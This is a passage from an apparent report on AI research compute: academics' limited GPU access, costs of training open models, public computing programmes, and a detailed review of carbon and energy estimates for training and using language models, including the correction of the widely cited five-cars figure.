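*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 about the computing resources they could use for a single project. Most had between one and eight GPUs, typically for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Some waited two or three days for a GPU, and longer before conference deadlines. On a five-point scale, 66% rated their satisfaction with their university's computers at 3 or lower. The respondents volunteered through social media and academic chat groups, so dissatisfied researchers may be over-represented.

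Four A100s, the data-centre GPUs that many academics used, would need about 32,000 years to repeat the training of Grok 4 if they did useful work 40% of the time. Academic hardware is therefore more than a few years behind. But Khandelwal and colleagues found that small models were more feasible to train on such hardware than many academics assumed. Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, originally took 64 GPUs three days, or 192 GPU-days. They timed a few training steps under thousands of different settings and estimated by extrapolation that four A100s could train it in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. A machine with four A100s cost about $85,000.

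The threefold saving is harder to get in practice. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports retraining models of this type to study whether the order of training data matters. The one-billion-parameter version took 5,700 A100-hours, or about 238 GPU-days, which is more than the original took. Even so, a university group with 16 A100s could train it in about 15 days.

Training costs rise quickly with model size, because larger models also tend to train on more data and fit less easily into memory. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters would take 77 days to train on eight A100s, according to the optimised estimate. Only 17% of the survey's respondents trained any language or vision model from scratch, and those models had under a billion parameters.

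### Influential ideas on small budgets

An idea can be cheap to test even if its eventual use is expensive. The appendix to OpenAI's 2018 post lists several important results that took little compute. At the price of 10¹⁷ operations per dollar that Thompson and colleagues used in 2020, the final training runs would have cost roughly this much:

| Result | Main institution | Training cost at 2020 prices |
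|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoders (2013), a method for generating data | University of Amsterdam | less than one cent |
| Generative adversarial networks (2014), for producing realistic images | University of Montreal | up to $5 |
| Attention for translation (2014), which lets a model focus on the relevant words | University of Montreal | $16 |
| The Transformer (2017) | Google | $77 |

These sums exclude salaries and failed experiments, but they show that compute did not limit such work. All four results predate the forecasts, however, so they can't show whether universities remained influential afterwards. The Transformer also came from a company with far more compute than the experiment needed.

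FlashAttention and Muon are good examples from later years. Researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo introduced FlashAttention in 2022. It speeds up Transformers by moving less data in and out of a GPU's memory. It is now a standard tool, and Khandelwal and colleagues used it to get their faster training times. Muon is a training method that came out of the public contest to train a small language model.

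Broader surveys show that academics kept studying large models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Of these papers, 4,851 had a senior author at a university and 1,425 had one at a company. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. Only 13% of the papers dealt with pretraining, while 36% dealt with adapting finished models and 49% with using them.

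Hao and colleagues found that papers from institutions with more computing power tended to get more citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. From 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84–90% of the reported computing power, but only 27–32% of the citations and 20–33% of the awards.

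After accounting for differences in topic, year and conference, papers that used ten times as much hardware ranked 3.5 percentage points higher in citations, the difference between the 50th percentile and about the 53rd or 54th. Hardware explained less than half a percentage point of additional variance in the rankings.

This is strong evidence that academics can do influential work without a large cluster, but weaker evidence about the value of compute at the frontier. Only 38.5% of the papers stated both the type and the number of GPUs, and the hardware figures do not include how long the GPUs ran. More importantly, the sample can't include academic experiments that never took place for lack of compute, and companies often describe their largest models in reports that they do not submit to these conferences.

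### Studying models that companies built

Academics could write so many papers about large models because companies let them use models that were expensive to train. Google released BERT, a language model, in 2018, and by 2021 about 3% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, studied or built on it, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, was the most common choice in the later papers that Hao and colleagues examined. The best open-weight models are now months behind the leading closed ones, so academics can study models close to the frontier directly.

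Access to closed models through an interface is also cheap for many purposes. *OpenMHC* (2026), a project on AI models for data from wearable devices, used Google's Gemini for one of its comparisons, which would have cost about $3,400 at list price. The rest of the project took up to 3,600 GPU-hours, or about $7,000 at $2 an hour, and well over half of that went on tuning and on experiments that did not contribute to the reported results. These are normal sums for a research grant. But few university groups could spend as much on AI agents as OpenAI's researchers do.

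A free allocation from Google covered the project's use of Gemini. Such access is useful, but the main objection to relying on companies is that they can end a programme, withdraw a model or change it during a study, and they decide what outsiders may examine. According to Stanford HAI, 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were available through a programming interface, 80 came without their training code, and only four had open-source training code.

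Open weights solve part of this problem, because researchers can keep a copy of the model, inspect it and train it further. But they cannot tell what caused the model's behaviour without knowing what data it was trained on. OpenAI could search GPT-3's training data for benchmark questions, while an outsider who has just the finished model can only look for signs of contamination.

Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when few groups can afford controlled experiments. OpenAI's CLIP, a 2021 model that connects images with text, performed much better than earlier systems. Researchers credited its training objective, which rewarded the model for matching each image to its caption. Controlled comparisons later showed that the objective contributed less than they had thought, but the full correction took about three years, during which other groups had less reason to explore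 alternatives.

Industry's larger role may also make such checks harder. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models, Besiroglu and colleagues found that purely academic teams released their code 81% of the time. Their regression implies a rate of about 49% for teams entirely from industry. The sample is small, but the difference is plausible because companies have trade secrets to protect.

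Fully open models, with published data and training code as well as weights, avoid most of these restrictions. Nonprofits and universities have trained several. The table lists their pretraining compute, estimated at six operations per parameter per token following OpenAI's method for AlexNet, and its cost at MIT FutureTech's 2026 price.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Cost at 2026 prices |
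|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B (2023) | EleutherAI, a nonprofit | 1 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2 × 10²¹ | $2,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit | 32 billion | about 6 trillion | 10²⁴ | $1 million |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Swiss universities and their national supercomputing centre | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | $7 million |

Grok 4's training took about 80 times as much compute as Apertus's and 500 times as much as Olmo 3's. But Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3.1 Think, a later version of Olmo 3, achieved results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks, and credits careful selection of the training data. A few benchmarks do not establish that the two models are equally capable, but a somewhat weaker, fully open model is more useful than a stronger closed one for research on how training data shape a model.

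### What public computing programmes delivered

Governments followed the advice to fund academic compute, but their programmes are small compared with industry's spending. The US launched a pilot of its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, with companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners. It gives researchers access to computers, data and models from public and private providers. The US National Science Foundation says the pilot has supported over 800 research projects. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reported in September that it was becoming permanent.

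The permanent version of NAIRR has a budget for administration but not for a large new computer. Bruch (2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to operate it. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, this money cannot pay for research or infrastructure. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost more than $35 million a day.

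Other programmes do add capacity. In August 2026, the NSF announced $100 million for regional AI computing hubs. That month, New York's universities got a shared machine, which the University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Beta now fully online* (2026) calls the country's most powerful academic research computer. In October, Georgia Tech opened its Nexus supercomputer, built with NSF support, to researchers across the US (Georgia Tech, 2026).

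Shared computers don't necessarily help the universities that fell behind in Ahmed and Wahed's data. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on US national resources between 2014 and 2023. Getting an allocation takes a good proposal, technical staff and time away from teaching, all of which richer universities can provide more easily. The figures end before NAIRR began, so NAIRR may turn out to share computing time more evenly.

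Britain bought its own machines for its AI Research Resource. The first stage cost £250 million and centred on two supercomputers, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, describes a government-commissioned evaluation that counted 414 projects from 43 universities. About two-fifths of all users said the resource had led to innovations, products or services. It met demand in the period under review, but the evaluators already saw signs that capacity was becoming a constraint, partly because the government was also offering access to start-ups.

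National facilities supplied just under a third of the computing that British academics reported using in a separate survey. The survey probably over-represented users of those facilities, so the true share may be lower. In Canada, the national platform could meet only about 20% of academics' demand for GPUs in the years before 2023, according to the *Science* article.

Even a large national machine would not let universities train frontier models for long. Switzerland planned about 10,000 H100-class chips for its universities. If all of them trained one model at 40% utilization, they could match GPT-4's training compute in two months, but matching Grok 4's would take four years. Every other project would have to wait, and the largest training runs would have grown larger by then. The same machine could repeat the training of Apertus in less than three weeks, or train thousands of models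 the size of Pythia-1B in a month.

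## Energy and carbon estimates

In their 2020 paper, Thompson and colleagues paired each dollar forecast with a carbon forecast and called progress along current lines "economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable". They took both the emission factors and the prices from a 2019 study whose most famous figure was about 88 times too high.

### What Strubell and colleagues measured

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated the electricity, carbon emissions and cost of training several language models. They ran the models on graphics cards at the University of Massachusetts Amherst for up to a day each and repeatedly recorded how much power the GPUs and ordinary processors drew. The original papers supplied the full training times and the number of chips. They then calculated

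electricity (kWh) = 1.58 × hours × power of processors, memory and GPUs (watts) ÷ 1,000

The factor of 1.58 covers the data centre's overheads, mainly cooling. An average data centre in 2018 used 1.58 units of electricity for every unit that reached its computers. To estimate emissions, Strubell and colleagues multiplied the resulting electricity use by the US average of 0.954 pounds (0.43 kg) of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. To estimate cost, they multiplied hours of chip use by cloud rental prices.

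| Computation | Hardware | Hours | Electricity (kWh) | Emissions | Cloud cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base | 8 GPUs | 12 | 27 | 12 kg | $41–140 |
| Transformer, big | 8 GPUs | 84 | 201 | 87 kg | $289–981 |
| ELMo | 3 GPUs | 336 | 275 | 119 kg | $433–1,472 |
| BERT, base | 64 GPUs | 79 | 1,507 | 652 kg | $3,751–12,571 |
| GPT-2 | 32 TPUs | 168 | unknown | unknown | $12,902–43,008 |
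| Search for the Evolved Transformer | 8 GPUs | 274,120 | 656,347 | 284 tonnes | $0.9–3.2 million |

They could not estimate emissions for GPT-2 because Google had not published how much power its TPUs drew.

They also examined the logs of their own project to build a system for analysing sentences. A single training run emitted about 18 kg of CO2, but developing the system took 4,789 training jobs over six months and emitted about 36 tonnes, 2,000 times as much. Renting the GPUs for these jobs would have cost $103,000 to $350,000, while the electricity cost $9,870.

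The study became famous for the last row of its table, which gives a figure of 284 tonnes. That equals the lifetime emissions of five average American cars, at about 57 tonnes each including fuel. The row estimates emissions from Google researchers' automated search for a better version of the Transformer, not from training a single model. The search tried 15,000 designs, dropped most of them early, and took 979 million training steps in all. Strubell and colleagues scaled up from the big Transformer, which needed 84 hours on eight GPUs for 300,000 steps.

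### The "Green AI" proposal

A month later, in *Green AI*, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) proposed that researchers compete on efficiency as well as accuracy. They used "Red AI" for research that gets better results by using massive computing power, and "Green AI" for research that gets new results without using more compute, and ideally using less. In a sample of 60 papers from three leading conferences, 75% to 90% of those from each conference aimed to improve accuracy. At the two more experimental conferences, only 10% and 20% claimed a gain in efficiency.

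They summarised the cost of a result as

cost ∝ E × D × H

where E is the cost of processing one example, D the size of the training dataset, and H the number of experiments needed to settle on a design. Most earlier work on efficiency had only tried to reduce E. H is easy to overlook because papers often report just the final model, but one Google search had trained more than 12,800 networks.

Schwartz and colleagues worked at the Allen Institute and shared its aim of having papers report the resources used to produce a result. They preferred counting operations to measuring carbon or electricity because the same computation emits more carbon in a region that burns coal and uses more electricity on an old chip. Operation counts allow a fair comparison of two methods wherever researchers ran them.

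The number of operations is a poor guide to energy use. Fetching a number from a computer's main memory takes about 6,000 times as much energy as a 16-bit operation, according to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022). In one case, an automated search found models that ran faster despite using 2.4 times as many operations. Operation counts are useful for comparing algorithms, but estimating emissions also requires the chips' power draw, the running time and the source of the electricity.

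### The correction

Google had the missing data. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), including all the researchers who had carried out the search, recalculated its emissions in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*.

The largest error concerned the models in the search. To save time and money, the researchers had tested designs on a small proxy task and scaled up only the best ones. They used the base Transformer, which takes 2.3 times less computation per step than the big one, and an eighth as much text per step. Strubell and colleagues had assumed full-size models throughout. The other corrections concerned where the search ran:

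| Correction | Reduction | Remaining estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | | 284 tonnes |
| Base model instead of the big one | 2.3 times | 122 tonnes |
| An eighth as much text per step | 8 times | 15.2 tonnes |
| Google's TPUs instead of 2016 GPUs | 3.3 times | 4.6 tonnes |
| Overhead of 1.10 instead of 1.58 | 1.4 times | 3.2 tonnes |

Together, these corrections reduce the estimate by a factor of 88. None of the reduction comes from cleaner electricity, because the power used at Google's data centre in Georgia was about as carbon-intensive as the US average.

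Google used the Evolved Transformer in its chatbot Meena. Patterson and colleagues estimate that this cut the emissions of a single training run by 48.5 tonnes, 15 times what the search had emitted.

In a Twitter thread, Strubell replied that the original estimate had been completely reasonable given the information available in 2019. Google's figure was more accurate mainly because its researchers had proprietary data, such as the carbon intensity of its data centres. Strubell also objected that revisiting an old estimate drew attention away from newer, much larger models.

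The reply is partly right. Carbon intensity made almost no difference, and the published paper on the search did mention the small proxy task, which accounts for a factor of 18.7. But Patterson and colleagues concede that the necessary details were scattered over several subsections. Strubell and colleagues also estimated the search time on a TPU, this time using the speed of the base model. They got 32,623 hours, almost exactly Google's later figure of 32,633. With Google's measured power draw of 208 watts, their method would have given about 4.6 tonnes. The power draw was not public, so they gave a carbon figure only for the GPU estimate.

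### How the estimate spread

*MIT Technology Review* ran the five-car comparison as a headline on 6 June 2019, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Training of AI models contributes to carbon emissions* (2019). The headline referred to training "a single AI model" and did not mention a search. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traces the story's spread to a tweet in which one of the researchers shared the table of estimates. Strubell, who co-wrote both papers, had written the earlier one for specialists who knew the difference between a search and a training run.

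Thompson and colleagues repeated the confusion in 2020. They described the Evolved Transformer as an extreme example of a system that "used more than 2 million GPU hours and cost millions of dollars to run". Both figures come from the disputed estimate:

274,120 hours × 8 GPUs = 2.19 million GPU-hours

On the same type of GPU, the search would really have taken about 118,000 hours. Training the model it found took 120 TPU-hours and cost $40, according to the 2022 paper by Patterson and colleagues. They estimated that this training emitted 2.4 kg, 120,000 times less than the 284 tonnes some papers had given. This comparison makes Google look somewhat better than it should, because the 2.4 kg includes a deduction for clean electricity that the company bought for the local grid. Without the deduction, the figure is 14.3 kg, about 20,000 times less than 284 tonnes.

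Thompson and colleagues' argument that researchers were running more machines for longer does not depend on this example, because NoisyStudent took about 144,000 TPU-hours, several times as many as the search actually used.

### A month of New York City's emissions

Thompson and colleagues forecast that a model with an ImageNet error of 5% would cause 10¹⁰ pounds of carbon dioxide emissions, or about 4.5 million tonnes. In their 2021 article, they compared this to New York City's monthly emissions. For an error of 1%, they forecast 10²⁰ pounds, more than the world would emit in a million years at the 2018 rate.

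For their New York comparison, Thompson and colleagues took the emissions per hour of computing from the 2019 study, not the total for the search. The mistake about the proxy task therefore did not affect their forecast, and the 88-fold correction does not apply to it. In 2022 Patterson and colleagues nevertheless quoted the comparison as a worrisome extrapolation from faulty estimates.

The data that Patterson and colleagues published on GPT-3 provide a check. OpenAI trained it on GPUs with a peak speed of 125 × 10¹² operations per second, each drawing 330 watts, in a data centre with an overhead of 1.10. At peak speed, which is how hardware burden counts operations, the run of 10²⁸ operations would take 22 billion GPU-hours:

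22 billion hours × 0.33 kW × 1.10 ≈ 8 billion kWh

At the US average of 0.429 kg per kilowatt-hour, this comes to about 3.5 million tonnes, close to the original forecast, so the conversion was reasonable for 2020. The carbon forecast's main weaknesses were the ones it shared with the $100 billion estimate. The 2022 revision cut the required compute 100-fold, which would have lowered the carbon forecast to about 45,000 tonnes.

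Electricity would also have been a small part of the cost. At the 12 cents per kilowatt-hour that Strubell and colleagues used, 8 billion kWh would have cost about $1 billion, or 1% of the forecast $100 billion.

### Did the footprint of training shrink?

In their 2022 paper, Patterson and colleagues forecast that the total carbon footprint of machine-learning training would level off and then shrink before the end of the decade. They made this conditional on everyone in the field adopting four practices:

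- **Efficient models**, such as ones that use only some of their parameters for each token, reduce computation by a factor of 5 to 10.
- **Chips designed for machine learning** do 2 to 5 times as much work per watt.
- **Cloud data centres** use 1.4 to 2 times less energy than a typical company's own.
- **Locations with clean electricity** reduce emissions by a further factor of 5 to 10.

By 2021, matching the quality of the original 2017 Transformer took 83 times less energy and caused 747 times less carbon emissions. Google's 2021 language model GLaM outperformed GPT-3 while using 2.8 times less energy. Its emissions were 14 times lower, mostly because Google trained it in Oklahoma, where the electricity was about five times cleaner.

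Patterson and colleagues reported that machine learning took 10–15% of Google's electricity in one week of April in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021, and concluded that its energy use was "not skyrocketing". However, Google's total consumption rose from 12.2 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in 2019 to 15.4 in 2020, so machine learning's consumption would have risen by about 26% even if its share had stayed the same. Its share could also have grown by as much as half, from 10% to 15%, without leaving the reported range. Strubell called the measurements valuable but said the claim in the paper's title was unsupported.

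Early data from outside Google were mixed. *Counting Carbon* (2023) examined 95 models from nine years and found no consistent rise in emissions for each task. Emissions from translation models had peaked in 2019. Emissions from large language models then grew quickly. The table combines figures from Patterson and colleagues with developers' own reports, as cited by Luccioni and colleagues.

| Training | Emissions (tonnes) |
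|---|---|
| Search for the Evolved Transformer (2018) | 3 |
| T5, Google (2019) | 47 |
| Meena, Google (2019) | 96 |
| GPT-3, OpenAI (2020) | 552 |
| GLaM, Google (2021) | about 40 |
| Gemma family, Google (2024) | 1,248 |
| Llama 3 family, Meta (2024) | 11,390 |

The last two figures each cover several models, so they overstate the growth per model. Still, training a prominent language model now often emits more carbon than five cars do over their lifetimes, the amount Strubell and colleagues wrongly attributed to the search.

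The largest runs have probably emitted much more than Llama 3. Training Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as many operations as training GPT-3. If chips became 55% more energy-efficient each year, as Nvidia's best GPUs have, five years of progress would cut the energy per operation about ninefold. Grok 4's training would then have used about 180 times as much electricity as GPT-3's, or 230 million kWh, and emitted around 100,000 tonnes at the US grid's average emissions rate. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or three, but no plausible correction would bring it down to GPT-3's level.

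If the compute of the largest runs grows fivefold a year and work per watt by 55%, their electricity use more than triples each year. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) found that the impacts of training had grown and that efforts to reduce carbon had failed to curb them. Replacing chips often saves electricity, but making the new ones adds emissions and uses more metal. Patterson and colleagues left manufacturing out of their figures, although they suspected it was the bigger climate problem in information technology.

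Their forecast was conditional and has until 2030 to come true. Developers did widely adopt specialised chips, large data centres and models that use only some of their parameters at a time. Clean electricity has been harder to secure, and many of the newest AI supercomputers are expected to run mainly on coal or gas, according to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025). Even so, the forecast looks wrong mainly because compute grew much faster than efficiency.

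Outsiders cannot calculate the total footprint of training because most developers do not publish the necessary data. Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable models released since 2010 and found that the share with published energy or emissions figures peaked at 10% in 2022, then fell sharply. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) found such figures for less than 0.2% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Strubell's complaint about missing data has become more relevant since 2019.

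### Energy per query

The most widely repeated estimate of the energy needed to use a model is 3 watt-hours per ChatGPT request, ten times as much as a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues traced it to a 2023 interview in which John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, said that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Hennessy had no inside knowledge of OpenAI. An analyst then multiplied Google's 2009 estimate of 0.3 watt-hours per search by ten. Of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use that Luccioni and colleagues checked in April 2025, 53 repeated the figure or the comparison. Nine also repeated the claim about five cars.

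Measured energy use varies widely among models that researchers can run themselves. Luccioni and colleagues report GPU energy equivalent to 0.00006 watt-hours per query for a tiny version of BERT and 3.4 for Command-R Plus, a large language model, which is a 57,000-fold difference. The popular figure is therefore plausible for some large models, but it is not a measurement of ChatGPT. No single number could describe every use of ChatGPT, because a reasoning model can generate many times more tokens for a hard question than for an easy one.

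Each query uses little energy, but a billion people each sending one 3.4 watt-hour query a day would use about 1.2 TWh a year, roughly five times the estimated energy used to train Grok 4. Agents would add far more to that total.

### Efficiency and total electricity use

Patterson and colleagues mostly measured the energy needed for a given result, while the climate depends on the total:

total energy = number of results × energy per result

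If the energy per answer falls tenfold and people ask for 20 times as many answers, total consumption doubles.

Between 2010 and 2018, computation in the world's data centres rose by 550%, but efficiency gains limited the rise in their electricity use to about 6%, bringing it to 205 TWh. Patterson and colleagues cited this as a reason not to expect energy use to explode. Consumption has roughly doubled since 2018. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) reports an estimate of 447 TWh for 2025 and a forecast of 565 TWh for 2026. The 2018 and later estimates may cover slightly different facilities, but this can hardly explain such a large increase.

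Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) publication of that title. In November 2026 the IEA warned that data centre energy demand could double by 2030, Euronews reported (*Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026).

These totals include ordinary computing such as storing files and streaming video, so AI is responsible for only part of the growth. Final training runs, which the carbon debate began with, are a tiny part of the totals. Grok 4's training used an estimated 0.23 TWh, about 0.05% of the electricity data centres used in 2025. Research experiments and the use of finished models use much more electricity.

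Wiesner and colleagues argue that efficiency alone will not limit total energy use. Demand for earlier services eventually reached a limit, because people can watch only so many hours of video. Reasoning models have no such limit, since they can always use more computation to search longer or check an answer again. Developers would therefore use any gain in efficiency for more reasoning, even if hardware became 10 times as efficient and software 1,000 times. Economists call this a rebound effect. William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

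Wiesner and colleagues also expect efficiency gains to become harder to find. Cooling offers little further saving. The best data centres already use only about 1.1 times as much electricity as their computing equipment does, so eliminating the overhead entirely would save only 9% of their electricity. Chips have more room to improve, and their work per watt was still rising quickly in 2025.

The argument's weakest claim is that demand is virtually unlimited. More reasoning is useful only while the better answer is worth the extra cost, and Patterson and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that budgets encourage efficiency. Rising consumption also does not prove a rebound effect, because people may be using more AI mainly because the models have improved, rather than because each token has become cheaper. But the conclusion requires only that demand grow faster than efficiency, as it has in recent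 years. The computing power of the world's AI chips grew about 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026. If work per watt improved by 55%, their electricity use rose by about 70%.

Wiesner and colleagues propose caps on the energy available to data centres, or taxes that make users pay for the environmental damage. A moderate carbon tax would do little to limit training. At $100 a tonne, the tax on Grok 4's estimated 100,000 tonnes of emissions would be $10 million, about 2% of the run's estimated $530 million cost. This might persuade a developer to build where electricity is cleaner, but probably not to train a smaller model. A cap would limit total energy use directly, but to enforce it, governments would need consumption data that most developers keep private.
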